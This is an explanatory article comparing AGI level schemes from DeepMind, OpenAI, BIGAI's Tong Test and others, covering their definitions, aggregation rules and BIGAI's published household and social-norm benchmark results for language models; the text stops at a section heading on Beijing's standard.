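# AGI level schemes from Chinese institutes, other developers and academics

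## What is a ladder of AGI levels, and what do the two best-known ones rank?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the full range of tasks that people can. A ladder of AGI levels, or level scheme, is an ordered set of named stages for ranking AI systems, or the field's progress, on the way to AGI and sometimes beyond it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI drew up the two best-known ladders. Research institutes, companies and academics in China and elsewhere have produced many others, and the schemes differ in what a system must do to reach a higher level.

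The term AGI dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it for systems that would match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Legg meant a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Both definitions leave open, among other things, which tasks count and which people the machine is compared with.

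These gaps matter when someone announces that AGI has arrived. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days the company's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. Legg thought the announcement premature and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). The journalist George Musser wrote the same month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

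More evidence about Astra would not necessarily end this dispute. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. The claim passed only under definitions that measure task performance. It did not pass under DeepMind's ladder, or under definitions based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under the economic definitions, it could not be decided without evidence that AI had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show how a model of late 2026 would fare. They do show that the verdicts differ because the definitions measure different quantities.

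A ladder can accommodate such rival definitions by placing them at different levels. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) made this part of their case for a ladder in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper better known as *Levels of AGI*. They modelled it on the levels for self-driving cars, which let engineers and policymakers discuss partial automation without first agreeing on when a car truly drives itself. They wanted each level of AGI to have its own tests, risks and suitable ways for people to work with the system. They placed the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at the lowest level of general AI, Legg's definition at the second and OpenAI's at the fourth.

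### The two ladders in brief

DeepMind's ladder rates AI systems on both performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). Above Level 0 (no AI), an "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. These levels apply separately to narrow and general systems. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, therefore counts as a Superhuman narrow system, while the chatbots of September 2023 counted as Emerging general systems.

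OpenAI's ladder ranks AI systems by the kind of work they can do. The company showed it to employees in July 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving*. It has five levels, in ascending order. Chatbots converse. Reasoners solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Agents can act for a user over several days, Innovators aid in invention, and Organizations do the work of an entire organisation. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the definitions from the company's own document, which are only a few words each. OpenAI's executives placed the company on the first level at the time, close to the second, and treated the scheme as a work in progress.

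### Five choices behind every scheme

The designer of a ladder has to choose what to rank, what to compare it with (the yardstick), and how to combine many results into one verdict (the aggregation rule). They must also decide whether the stages have to be reached in order, and whether having a body and good values counts towards a level. Some designers state these choices openly, while others leave readers to work them out.

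A ladder can rank a model alone or the whole system built around it, and the choice can affect the result. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues prefer to rank the whole system, including built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit the awkward consequence that a model becomes "more intelligent" when someone builds better software around it.

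Crediting one system with another's work creates a similar problem. An internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. AGI Society took the proof as evidence of what OpenAI was building, but warned against counting it among Astra's own abilities. That distinction is essential for DeepMind's ladder, which ranks systems. It matters less for OpenAI's, because the executives who first used that ladder placed the company itself on it.

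Morris and colleagues add that a system's potential should decide its level, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because they did not want its rank to fall when law, ethics or public opinion keeps it out of use. However, users may not get a system's full potential. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users found it too hard to write prompts that brought out its best work.

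The same system can rank higher or lower depending on whom it is compared with. DeepMind's 2023 ladder compares a system with adults who already have the skill in question, so a judge compares its English prose only with that of people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the ladder, later proposed comparing systems with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that writes working computer code would beat nearly everyone in that sample but a much smaller share of professional programmers. A superintelligent system on the 2023 ladder outperforms every individual human, whereas *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind report, requires it to be more capable than large organisations of humans.

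Definitions of AGI can also use money or work as a measure, but the economy changes. The short review *AGI Defined* notes that agriculture made up about 70% of the world's work in the early 1900s, so the internal combustion engine would have met OpenAI's charter definition at that time. Morris and colleagues also object to economic measures because some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value.

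Whether a system must reach the levels in order depends on how they are defined. DeepMind's levels are ordered by definition, since a system at the 90th percentile has already passed the 50th. OpenAI's levels are different kinds of activity, so a system could in principle reach a later one first. AlphaFold, for example, cannot hold a conversation but predicts protein structures better than leading scientists do, which arguably makes it an aid to discovery that never passed through the chatbot stage. OpenAI may have had only general-purpose systems in mind, but even then its sequence from agents to innovators to organisations is a forecast that could turn out wrong.

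DeepMind's researchers think physical skills make a system more general, but they don't require them for AGI. They accept that some knowledge of the world might be hard to acquire without a body, in which case robots would be one route to AGI but still not part of its definition. They are stricter about metacognition, a system's ability to monitor and direct its own thinking, and regard learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites for generality.

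The two ladders mostly leave out a system's values. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. They class its willingness to take risks and its agreement with human values as tendencies, which they consider important but leave to some other evaluation. A system could therefore rise through DeepMind's levels without having its values examined. Morris and colleagues did see a danger in uneven progress, and gave the example of a system that masters chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics. By contrast, the Tong Test, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), examines an agent in physical and social surroundings and grades its values alongside its abilities.

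### Levels, scores and roadmaps

The aggregation rule gets the least attention, though it often determines which level a system gets. Suppose an agent outperforms 95% of skilled adults at mathematics, 70% at writing and only 20% at learning an unfamiliar job, and a scheme calls a system "competent" at the 50th percentile.

| Rule | Result for this agent | Competent? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores | 61.7 | Yes |
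| Lowest score | 20 | No |
| At least half of the abilities at the 50th percentile | Two out of three | Yes |
| At least 90% of the abilities at the 50th percentile | Two out of three | No |
| No aggregation | 95, 70 and 20, side by side | No verdict |

DeepMind's rule lies somewhere between the third and fourth rows. A general system must reach a given standard on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues declined to say what share that is. They expected it to be very high, though probably below 100%. They also wrote that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system has not reached a level, which is hard to reconcile with allowing some failures. They proposed no benchmark, so every placement on their ladder, including their own placement of the 2023 chatbots, is a judgement. The agent in the table would probably not reach Competent,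 especially if the ability to learn new skills were required, which they also left undecided.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) set out five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that DeepMind's ladder treats a system as either narrow or general, and they looked at how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

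Other designers use the lowest score. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores an agent on a family of abilities, such as memory, by its worst result on any set of tests in that family, so results of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give a score of 0.4. A related approach is to require an agent to meet several thresholds at once. To reach the level called AAI-1 in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), an agent needs, among other things, a score of at least 0.5 for autonomy on bounded tasks and a success rate of at least 60% with three or more tools. Under both approaches, strength in one area can't make up for failure in another, but one badly designed test can hold a system down.

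Levels are ordinal, so they rank systems without measuring the distance between them. DeepMind's second level includes agents at both the 51st and 89th percentiles, but an agent at the 91st is in a higher level. A numerical score registers smaller changes, but it can also mislead. If the agent in the table improves at mathematics from the 95th percentile to the 99th, its average rises to 63, although it is no better at learning a job. The average also treats a point as equal everywhere on the scale, which is doubtful for percentiles, since moving from the 95th to the 99th may take far more skill than moving from the 50th to the 54th.

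Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms, producing a "cognitive profile" rather than a single number. The lowest score still matters, since they warn that a serious weakness in even one faculty would probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do. The profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems, and they found that existing benchmarks do not cover learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition well enough to produce real ones.

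A roadmap is looser than a scale. It is a developer's ordered list of the abilities it expects to build. "Reasoning first, then learning on the job, then running a company" is a roadmap, and the agent in the table can't be placed on it until someone specifies how much learning is enough. By this standard, OpenAI's five levels are closer to a roadmap than to a scale. The published descriptions compare Reasoners to humans and give a rough duration for Agents, but they include no test for either. Fortune (2024) remarked at the time that the tiers might make the company's progress look systematic and driven by metrics. Readers can still learn from a roadmap what a company means to build and in what order, but they can't use it to show that a system has failed to reach a stage.

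### Who drew the other schemes

BIGAI, founded in 2020 and directed by Song-Chun Zhu, is the Chinese institute with the most developed alternative, the Tong Test. The Beijing language-model developer Zhipu, the e-commerce and cloud computing group Alibaba, and the Shanghai model developer StepFun have each described their own steps to AGI. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing calculate a level from how often a system fails. Academics elsewhere have based levels on theories of human ability or on how well a system handles unfamiliar situations. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's co-founders, proposed a stage before AGI that he calls artificial capable intelligence. An AI would pass his test for it by turning $100,000 into $1 million.

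## How does the Tong Test define and grade general intelligence?

The Tong Test grades an AI agent by what it does in a simulated environment such as a home, where it handles objects, deals with people and has to notice for itself what needs doing. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *The Tong Test*, an article that the journal *Engineering* first put online in 2023. BIGAI's director, Song-Chun Zhu, is one of the ten authors. "Tong" (通) is the Chinese character for "general". The article describes and argues for the test but reports no scores.

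Peng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generality. An ordinary AI model generalises over data, so a model trained on photographs of cats can recognise a cat in a new photograph. AGI would have to generalise over tasks and cope with situations that nobody had planned for. They think earlier tests fail to measure this second kind. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, gives only a pass or a fail, depends on how much the judge knows and involves only language. Datasets of questions or images measure particular skills. Several simulated worlds let agents move around and manipulate things, but people fix the tasks in advance. The Tong Test instead calls for "dynamic embodied physical and social interactions", or DEPSI. In such an environment things change, and the agent has some kind of body and interacts with physical objects and other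 agents.

### Five features of a general system

Peng and colleagues say a test of AGI should assess five features: infinite tasks, self-driven task generation, value alignment, causal understanding and embodiment.

Peng and colleagues argue that a system must be able to perform infinitely many tasks to count as general. If 100 tasks are too few, they reason, 101 are surely too few as well, and if N tasks are not enough, neither are N + 1, so no finite number is enough. This argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which adding one grain never turns a few grains of sand into a heap, and it is no more reliable. Infinitely many tasks would not be enough either, since a program that adds whole numbers can do infinitely many sums. The argument is more convincing against fixed lists of tasks, because developers can train a system on everything in the list. People also perform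 only finitely many tasks in a lifetime, but they can take on one that nobody has defined before, and this is the ability Peng and colleagues want to test.

The Tong Test illustrates self-driven task generation with a household agent. A baby is crying on the floor, a hundred-dollar bill has fallen near some spilled coffee, and a small child asks for sharp scissors to play with. Developers can't write a rule or collect training data for every such case, because the number of possible cases is infinite. An agent with purposes of its own could explore, learn from people's reactions and handle more of these cases over time. The scissors case differs slightly from the other two because the agent does have an instruction and needs the judgement to refuse it.

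The Tong Test includes values because an agent that chooses its own tasks needs a basis for choosing. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the "value" of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its current policy. Peng and colleagues use the word more broadly, to mean a preference that holds across tasks, such as for tidiness over mess or cooperation over competition. They would give an agent the same basic dimensions of value that people have, so that it could learn human preferences from limited contact with people. Engineers could write in some values directly, such as a high value on human safety, and the agent could learn others from feedback. The proposal also calls for systems independent of the agent's values to restrict what it does, evidently because Peng and colleagues did not expect good values alone to keep people safe.

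Values give an agent a reason to act, and an understanding of causes lets it work out how. Peng and colleagues call this sequence the value-causality-behaviour chain and illustrate it with a monkey that wants bananas. Hunger creates the task. Gravity and the limits of the monkey's body rule out jumping two metres into the air, so it climbs the tree. The same chain explains why and how someone clears a messy table. A wish for tidiness creates the task, and physical laws determine how to stack the plates so they don't fall. Most existing tests of causal reasoning use written questions, which a system might answer correctly without being able to act on the answers in a real room.

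The Tong Test argues that AGI needs a body because its purpose is to serve human society, which requires taking part in people's lives and work. The body can be virtual, and an agent might appear as a teacher on a screen while demonstrating something with robot arms. Serving society is a good reason to test household agents, but a weak reason to include a body in the definition of general intelligence, because software without one can also be useful to people. Peng and colleagues make a better argument in their discussion of language models, where they suggest that some understanding of objects, people and causes may come only from exploring and acting. DeepMind's researchers also accepted that possibility but left physical skills out of their requirements.

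The list has since shrunk to three features. *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier proposal as handling infinite tasks, generating tasks autonomously and making decisions driven by values. *TongTest*, a book on the framework by Zhu and Peng, also counts three core features. The 2026 work still tests agents in DEPSI environments, so embodiment now looks more like a condition of the test than a feature that defines AGI.

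### What counts as a task

A computer can only generate endless tasks if it has a formal description of what a task is. Peng and colleagues define a task T as a pair of sets:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

The first set contains the states of the environment in which the task can begin, and the second contains the states in which it is complete. Each set has the form

φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, for i = 1, 2, …, k}

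Here, s is a complete state of the environment, each function f_i measures one feature of that state, t_i is the value the feature must have, and k is the number of features that matter. The definition uses sets because a changing environment is almost never in exactly the same state twice.

One of the Tong Test's examples is filling a cup with water, a task that a single feature is enough to define. This feature, f₁, is the amount of water in the cup as a fraction of what it can hold. The initial set contains every state in which f₁ = 0, and the target set contains every state in which f₁ = 1. The task is the same whether the cup is blue or white, on the table or in the sink. A second feature, f₂, equals 1 when the cup is within a particular person's reach and 0 otherwise. If the target requires both features to equal 1, the task becomes bringing that person a drink.

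States can be physical or social. The position of a cup is a physical state, while a person's belief about its position is a social state, which the definition represents as a probability. Telling someone that the cup is in the kitchen changes the social state without moving the cup. A task is more complex when the agent has to manipulate more of these states. Pressing a button is one of the simplest tasks, while making a tool and then using it for another task is much harder.

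The definition specifies only where a task starts and ends. An agent that floods the kitchen while filling the cup still reaches the target set, unless the task writer included a dry floor among the features. Peng and colleagues expect causal understanding and values to govern how the agent gets there, but the task writer must still foresee which side effects matter. They called for self-driven agents because of a similar problem, the need to list cases in advance. The definition also fits self-driven tasks awkwardly. When the agent comes across a crying baby, nobody has specified a target set, so the agent has to choose one and the examiner has to judge that choice.

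To generate tasks, the proposed platform represents a scene as a "parse graph", which breaks it down into its parts and the spatial, temporal and causal relations between them. Attributes that change over time, such as the amount of water in the cup, are called fluents. The platform can build new three-dimensional scenes by sampling different combinations of objects, fluents and actions, and it must build new ones for every test so that agents can't prepare for a particular room. People can enter some of the scenes through virtual reality, which makes those scenes less predictable. Because no examiner can run infinitely many tasks, Peng and colleagues settle for a finite sample that represents different combinations of abilities and values. Even one task for every combination of five levels in six dimensions would require 15,625 tasks.

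### From tasks to levels

The grading scheme divides an agent into a U-system, its understanding of physical and social rules, and a V-system, its values. BIGAI's 2026 brochure *迈向通用人工智能* links V with the Chinese concept of heart or mind (心) and U with that of principle (理), and describes V as driving U.

The Tong Test divides abilities into five dimensions: vision, natural language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each has five levels of increasing task complexity. Peng and colleagues based the levels on the milestones of infant development, the judgement of AI experts and a review of how AI has developed. These sources can imply different difficulties for the same task, such as counting to ten, which is a milestone for a small child but trivial for a computer.

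Values form a sixth dimension, also with five levels. The levels rise from physiological and survival needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group. This order draws on psychological theories such as Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which starts with food and safety. To find an agent's level, the examiner puts the agent in a scene without giving it a goal and watches what it does. If the agent moves a cup away from the edge of a table, Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that it values safety, although the act could have other explanations.

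An agent's level in each dimension is the highest level of task it can complete. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with cleaning a table, which they rate at level 2 for vision, 3 for motor skills, 3 for cognition and reasoning, and 2 for value. They give no level for language or learning, so an agent must complete other tasks to get a level in all six dimensions. The table below adds two invented tasks, with invented ratings, and assumes the agent completes all three.

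| Dimension | Cleaning a table | Laying a table to match a photograph | Learning a card game from spoken rules | Agent's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Language | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| Cognition and reasoning | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Motor skills | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Learning | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Value | 2 | 1 | – | 2 |

The result is six numbers: 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2. Peng and colleagues present the test as having five levels of AGI milestones, which BIGAI's brochure labels L1 to L5, but they give no rule for turning the six numbers into a single level. This agent would be at level 2 if the rule used the lowest number. It would be at level 3 if the rule rounded the average, which is 2.8, or required only that most dimensions reach that level. The six numbers are more informative than a single level, but without a rule nobody can say which level the agent has reached.

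Taking the highest level in each dimension also fails to show whether an agent can combine its abilities. The agent reached level 4 for vision on one task and level 3 for motor skills on another, so it has never shown that it can do both at once. Peng and colleagues want the test to measure how well an agent integrates its abilities, but recording each dimension separately leaves this out. Failures are hard to interpret too. An agent that can't clean the table may have misjudged where the plates were or simply dropped them.

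It can also be unclear whose abilities the test is grading. If a model lacks one of the abilities, such as movement, the platform is supposed to supply it from its own library through an adapter. A language model could then take the test, but its motor score would partly reflect BIGAI's added software. DeepMind's work has the same problem of whether to rank a model or the whole system around it.

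BIGAI's current official description, *General Testing*, keeps the six dimensions but puts more emphasis on comparing agents with children of particular ages, such as 3 to 4 or 5 to 6. Ages are easier to understand than levels from L1 to L5, but they still require an aggregation rule, because an agent could speak as well as a six-year-old but do jigsaws only as well as a toddler.

### Why the test puts values first

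The test's design follows from a research programme that Zhu has promoted since long before the test existed. Zhu spent 28 years in the United States, where he worked on computer vision and taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China in 2020 to found BIGAI. He calls his approach "small data, big task", in contrast to the usual "big data, small task", in which developers train a model on a huge number of examples to do something fairly narrow. In the abstract of an ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu describes himself as a pioneer of the big-data approach in the 1990s who has argued for the alternative since 2010.

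Zhu illustrates the difference by comparing a parrot, which can imitate many words, with a crow, which can achieve its own goals in the real world. Zhu likens current language models to the parrot. The comparison appears in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, which reproduces a 2025 feature from the journal *Science* that BIGAI and Peking University supported. An agent that learns from little data can't have seen examples of everything it will meet, so it needs an understanding of causes to work out what will happen and values to decide what to do. A test based on this view therefore measures self-driven behaviour in unfamiliar rooms and gives little credit for knowledge of text.

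Zhu also describes each agent mathematically as a point in a space with three components. C is an agent's cognitive architecture, the part that reasons and makes decisions. U is a set of "potential functions" that represent its skills, and V is a set of value functions that provide its motivation. The Tong Test gives levels to U and V but not to C, so two agents that think in very different ways could receive the same six numbers.

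BIGAI demonstrates these ideas with TongTong, a virtual girl who looks about three or four years old. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reproduces Zhu's account of her development. TongTong's first world was a desktop with toys, where she learned to pick up objects and pile them into shapes. BIGAI then enlarged the world to a room, and later to a three-bedroom apartment with parents, grandparents and a younger brother. A kindergarten and a small town followed, where TongTong had to question different people to find out who was responsible for a cat. Each stage added objects and people, which gave her more physical and social states to deal with. The Tong Test makes tasks harder in the same way.

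Zhu also sees gradual expansion as a safety measure. When the AI researcher Stuart Russell asked him in 2023 how people could keep AGI agents in check, Zhu compared them to robots that start in a cage and get more freedom as they prove safe. He proposed loosening the limits on both an agent's abilities and its values. BIGAI therefore has a practical reason to grade the two separately, since an agent might be ready for looser limits on one but not the other.

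The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found that BIGAI had chosen not to pursue the very large language models favoured by American and British companies. Other Chinese scientists share its doubts, according to CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. BIGAI therefore wrote a test that rewards the kind of agent it was already building. It has also used the test on that agent, TongTong, which it first matched to a child of three or four and later, in the brochure, to one of five or six. These ratings would be more convincing if they came from an examiner with no stake in TongTong.

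### Goertzel's objection

In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), Ben Goertzel, a long-standing AGI researcher who heads the company SingularityNET, found the test fairly reasonable for what he calls "human-capable AGI", but not for AGI in general. The scheme supports his view, since its ability levels draw on the development of human infants, its value levels draw on theories of human motivation, and many of its examples come from a human household. A system could be highly intelligent in some unfamiliar way and still score poorly because its goals don't include tidying rooms. An academic paper summarised in *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a post on Springer Nature's site for researchers, goes further and challenges the use of human intelligence as a benchmark for AGI, arguing that autonomous systems may develop goals and values that diverge from ours.

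Peng and colleagues could reply that they never set out to measure every possible intelligence. They want AGI that serves people and shares their values, and a human standard is reasonable for that purpose. But a low score would then show only that an agent was not ready to help in a home. The agent might still be generally intelligent in some other sense.

Goertzel also doubted that any single test could settle whether a system is AGI. He argued that general intelligence has many dimensions and is not defined precisely enough to measure the way a thermometer measures temperature. He would use standardised environments like BIGAI's to study unfinished systems, without treating the results as definitive. This objection applies more strongly to the L1 to L5 labels, or to a statement that an agent has the mind of a five-year-old, than to the six numbers, which already show an agent's strengths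 and weaknesses separately.

### Do language models still lack what the test requires?

Peng and colleagues concluded in their original article that language models such as the GPT series were not AGI. The models came close to human performance on text, but they could not set their own tasks, had no value system aligned with that of human society and were far from able to handle unexpected events in a home. Peng and colleagues also cited experiments comparing language models with children, in which the models had particular trouble with causal reasoning. Zhu goes further and believes that large language models will never reach AGI, according to a Guardian passage quoted in the forum thread *Guardian article on Song-Chun Zhu*.

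The agents of late 2026 have weakened part of this case. The models BIGAI itself now tests take in images as well as text, so they are no longer limited to language. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a more serious challenge. That test puts an agent in unfamiliar environments, where it has to work out what its actions cause and what its goal is. GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% once an adapter preserved its reasoning between requests. Peng and colleagues had suggested that such causal reasoning might depend on embodied exploration and could not come from language alone. Astra has no physical body, although it did have an environment to explore.

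However, ARC-AGI-3 does not fully test self-driven behaviour, because its designers have put a goal in each environment for the agent to discover. In the household example, the agent must decide for itself that a crying baby calls for action. Success at finding hidden goals is only indirect evidence that it would do so.

The claim about values was too strong even by the article's own standard. Peng and colleagues allow an agent to acquire values implicitly, by learning from human preferences. Developers routinely train language models on people's judgements of their answers, so these models have values in the article's sense. Checking whether a model has the right values and acts on them consistently requires a separate test.

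Results on embodied tasks are the best remaining support for BIGAI's position. On the leaderboard in BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, the top model averages only 24.5 out of 100 on household tasks. But the five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, all date from 2025, so their scores are little evidence of how Astra would do. A fairer trial would test a model of Astra's generation in BIGAI's simulated home, using software that preserves its reasoning between steps. It would also include some scenes with no assigned task.

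## What has the Tong Test measured so far?

BIGAI has ranked 17 AI models on household tasks, compared some of them with people in unfamiliar homes, and helped write a Beijing city standard for testing AGI. Peng and colleagues proposed giving a level in each of six dimensions, but the rankings and the standard produce scores instead.

### The simulated world

The tests run in a simulator that Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *TongSIM*. They built it on Unreal Engine, software for making video games. It has 115 indoor scenes, including flats, cafés, shops and a medieval castle, and a continuous town with schools, hospitals and traffic. Designers laid out the rooms by hand. Software then recombined the rooms and moved or replaced objects, and the designers removed results that made no sense. The objects follow some causal rules. For example, a lamp works only if it has power and someone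 has switched it on, so an agent can look for the cause if flipping the switch does nothing.

The simulator comes with several kinds of test, not all of which are informative about AGI. In one, an agent collects paper balls scattered through several rooms. People always succeeded, while a program trained for this one task succeeded 60% of the time. In another, a robot has to cross a crowd of 30 pedestrians. A person steering it by keyboard scored 92.7 out of 100, and the better of two conventional route planners scored 43.1. Neither test involved a general-purpose model.

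Language models took a seating test, in which the agent asks guests about their preferences, inspects the room and decides who should sit where. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 47.8. Every model was worse at satisfying guests' preferences about their physical surroundings than their preferences about the other guests. Sun and colleagues concluded that spatial ability limits how well an agent handles social situations like this one.

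### Eight household tasks

The main ranking on BIGAI's website comes from *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025). In it, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on eight activities that children take up in their first six years.

| Task | What earns points | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | Correct answers | 68.06 | 69.06 (GPT-5) |
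| Counting objects | Correct answers | 48.00 | 54.00 (o3) |
| Setting tables | A sensible, neat arrangement | 26.68 | 28.68 (GPT-5) |
| Tidying rooms | Share of items put away correctly | 22.77 | 23.22 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Packing luggage | Points for each suitable item | 12.38 | 12.38 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Building with blocks | Similarity to the target shape | 10.00 | 12.50 (Doubao-1.5-vision-pro) |
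| Jigsaw puzzles | Pieces in the right place | 5.05 | 8.00 (Grok 3) |
| Understanding buttons | Correct answers | 3.33 | 5.00 (Doubao-1.5-vision-pro) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 24.53 out of 100, and Llama-3.2 the lowest, 2.81.

In tasks that involve handling objects, the model receives three pictures at each step, one straight ahead and one to either side, along with a text list of objects and their names, colours and positions. It writes out its reasoning and picks an action from a menu, such as walking to a cup and picking it up. The simulator carries out the action and sends new pictures, until the model declares the task finished or time runs out. The models scored badly even though the software gave them much of the visual information as text and handled all of the hand control.

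The models did best at counting objects and selecting gifts, where they only had to answer in words. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 13.4 on the other six tasks. The buttons task also ends with an answer in words, but the model first has to press each button and work out whether it controls a door, a fan or a light. ARC-AGI-3 contains similar problems, and GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded on it, so the buttons result may be the most out of date of the eight.

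Zhang and colleagues gave the models no separate memory, search or other tools, because they wanted to measure the models themselves. They accept that this may have lowered the scores. The results are also a poor guide to how a finished household robot would perform, because its makers would add any tools that helped.

The average is also hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues did not try to make the eight tasks equally difficult, and some barely distinguish good models from bad ones. All 17 models scored between 4.5 and 8 on jigsaws, where Qwen-VL-plus, second to last overall, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. BIGAI says on its website that the scores measure how often a model completes the tasks, but this is true only of tasks with right and wrong answers. The others give partial credit, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 24.53 does not mean that it completed a quarter of what it tried.

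The study has no human scores to compare with these, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that people could reliably do things that are part of early childhood.

BIGAI launched the website in March 2026 and said it would keep the results up to date, according to its *Latest Updates*. In late November, the top five models were still all from 2025.

### Unfamiliar homes

A model may do well on a public test because its training data included the questions. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* by generating tasks inside homes that were new to the models. An agent moves randomly through a home while software records pictures and the names and positions of objects. The software turns these records into tasks. For example, it uses a picture of a table and the label "table" to ask what the object is.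 The agent then carries out some of the tasks, which produces more records and more tasks.

The software can also make new kinds of task by recombining old ones. He and colleagues keep the Tong Test's idea that a task is a starting state and a final state, but describe each state as a graph of objects, relations and attributes. For example, the software can turn a search for a named object into a search by appearance by replacing the name with a picture.

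Two rounds in ten homes produced 87,876 tasks. This is BIGAI's most practical answer so far to its own demand for infinite tasks, but the tasks belong to only about ten types, and many are near-duplicates. He et al. found that, on average, only 54% of the first-round tasks that GPT-4o had worded were clearly different from one another, up from 31% without their method.

Eight models and seven people then attempted 848 of the tasks. On BIGAI's website, the people rank first with a total of 74.74, followed by o3 with 67.70 and GPT-5 with 60.76. Each total is the plain average of scores on seven kinds of task, one of which is misleading. This task, "mirror counting", involves counting the objects that appear in a mirror. People scored 83%, less than any of the models, because they often counted the real objects instead of the reflections. Most of the scenes had no mirror, so the right answer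 was often zero. Without this task, the averages would be 73.4 for people and 62.6 for o3, and the gap would grow from 7 points to almost 11.

People had their biggest advantage in naming objects, where they scored 74%, compared with 42% for o3 and 5% for Claude Opus 4. Claude's score is strangely low for a model that can describe photographs, and the test may have been strict about which labels it accepted.

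The ranking also leaves out navigation, where a model must move through the home to find something. He and colleagues tried 100 such tasks on only two models because the tasks require a lot of computing. GPT-4o found its target within ten steps 62% of the time, compared with 38% for o1. The older GPT-4o did better because o1 often walked away from an object already in view. A ranking of embodied ability that included these tasks would be closer to what the Tong Test set out to measure.

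### Newer models and unstated rules

BIGAI has also tested models from 2026, but on a different kind of problem. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 short scenarios in the simulator. Each has an ordinary goal that the agent can reach while either following or breaking an unstated social rule. For instance, the agent might have to get to the other side of a road, with a crossing in view but no instruction to use it. Other scenarios involve queues, private rooms, dirty dishes and taps left running. The model writes a plan, and two separate checks determine whether the plan reaches the goal and whether it follows the rule.

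The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the rule in 24.7%. They did better with a broad hint, such as a mention of traffic rules, and better still when told the exact rule. Zhao and colleagues also found that a description of the relevant objects in the scene helped Gemini 3 Pro more than five general norms retrieved from a database did. The models seem to have learned the rules but fail to recognize when one applies. If so, better perception might fix much of the problem without changing the models' priorities.

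NormAct's tasks are shorter than the household study's, and a model only has to plan them, so the 67.4% does not show that models have nearly tripled their performance since that study. BIGAI lists NormAct under *Specialized Testing*, with tests of particular skills such as geometry and abstract reasoning, so its results do not affect the general ranking.

### Beijing's standard

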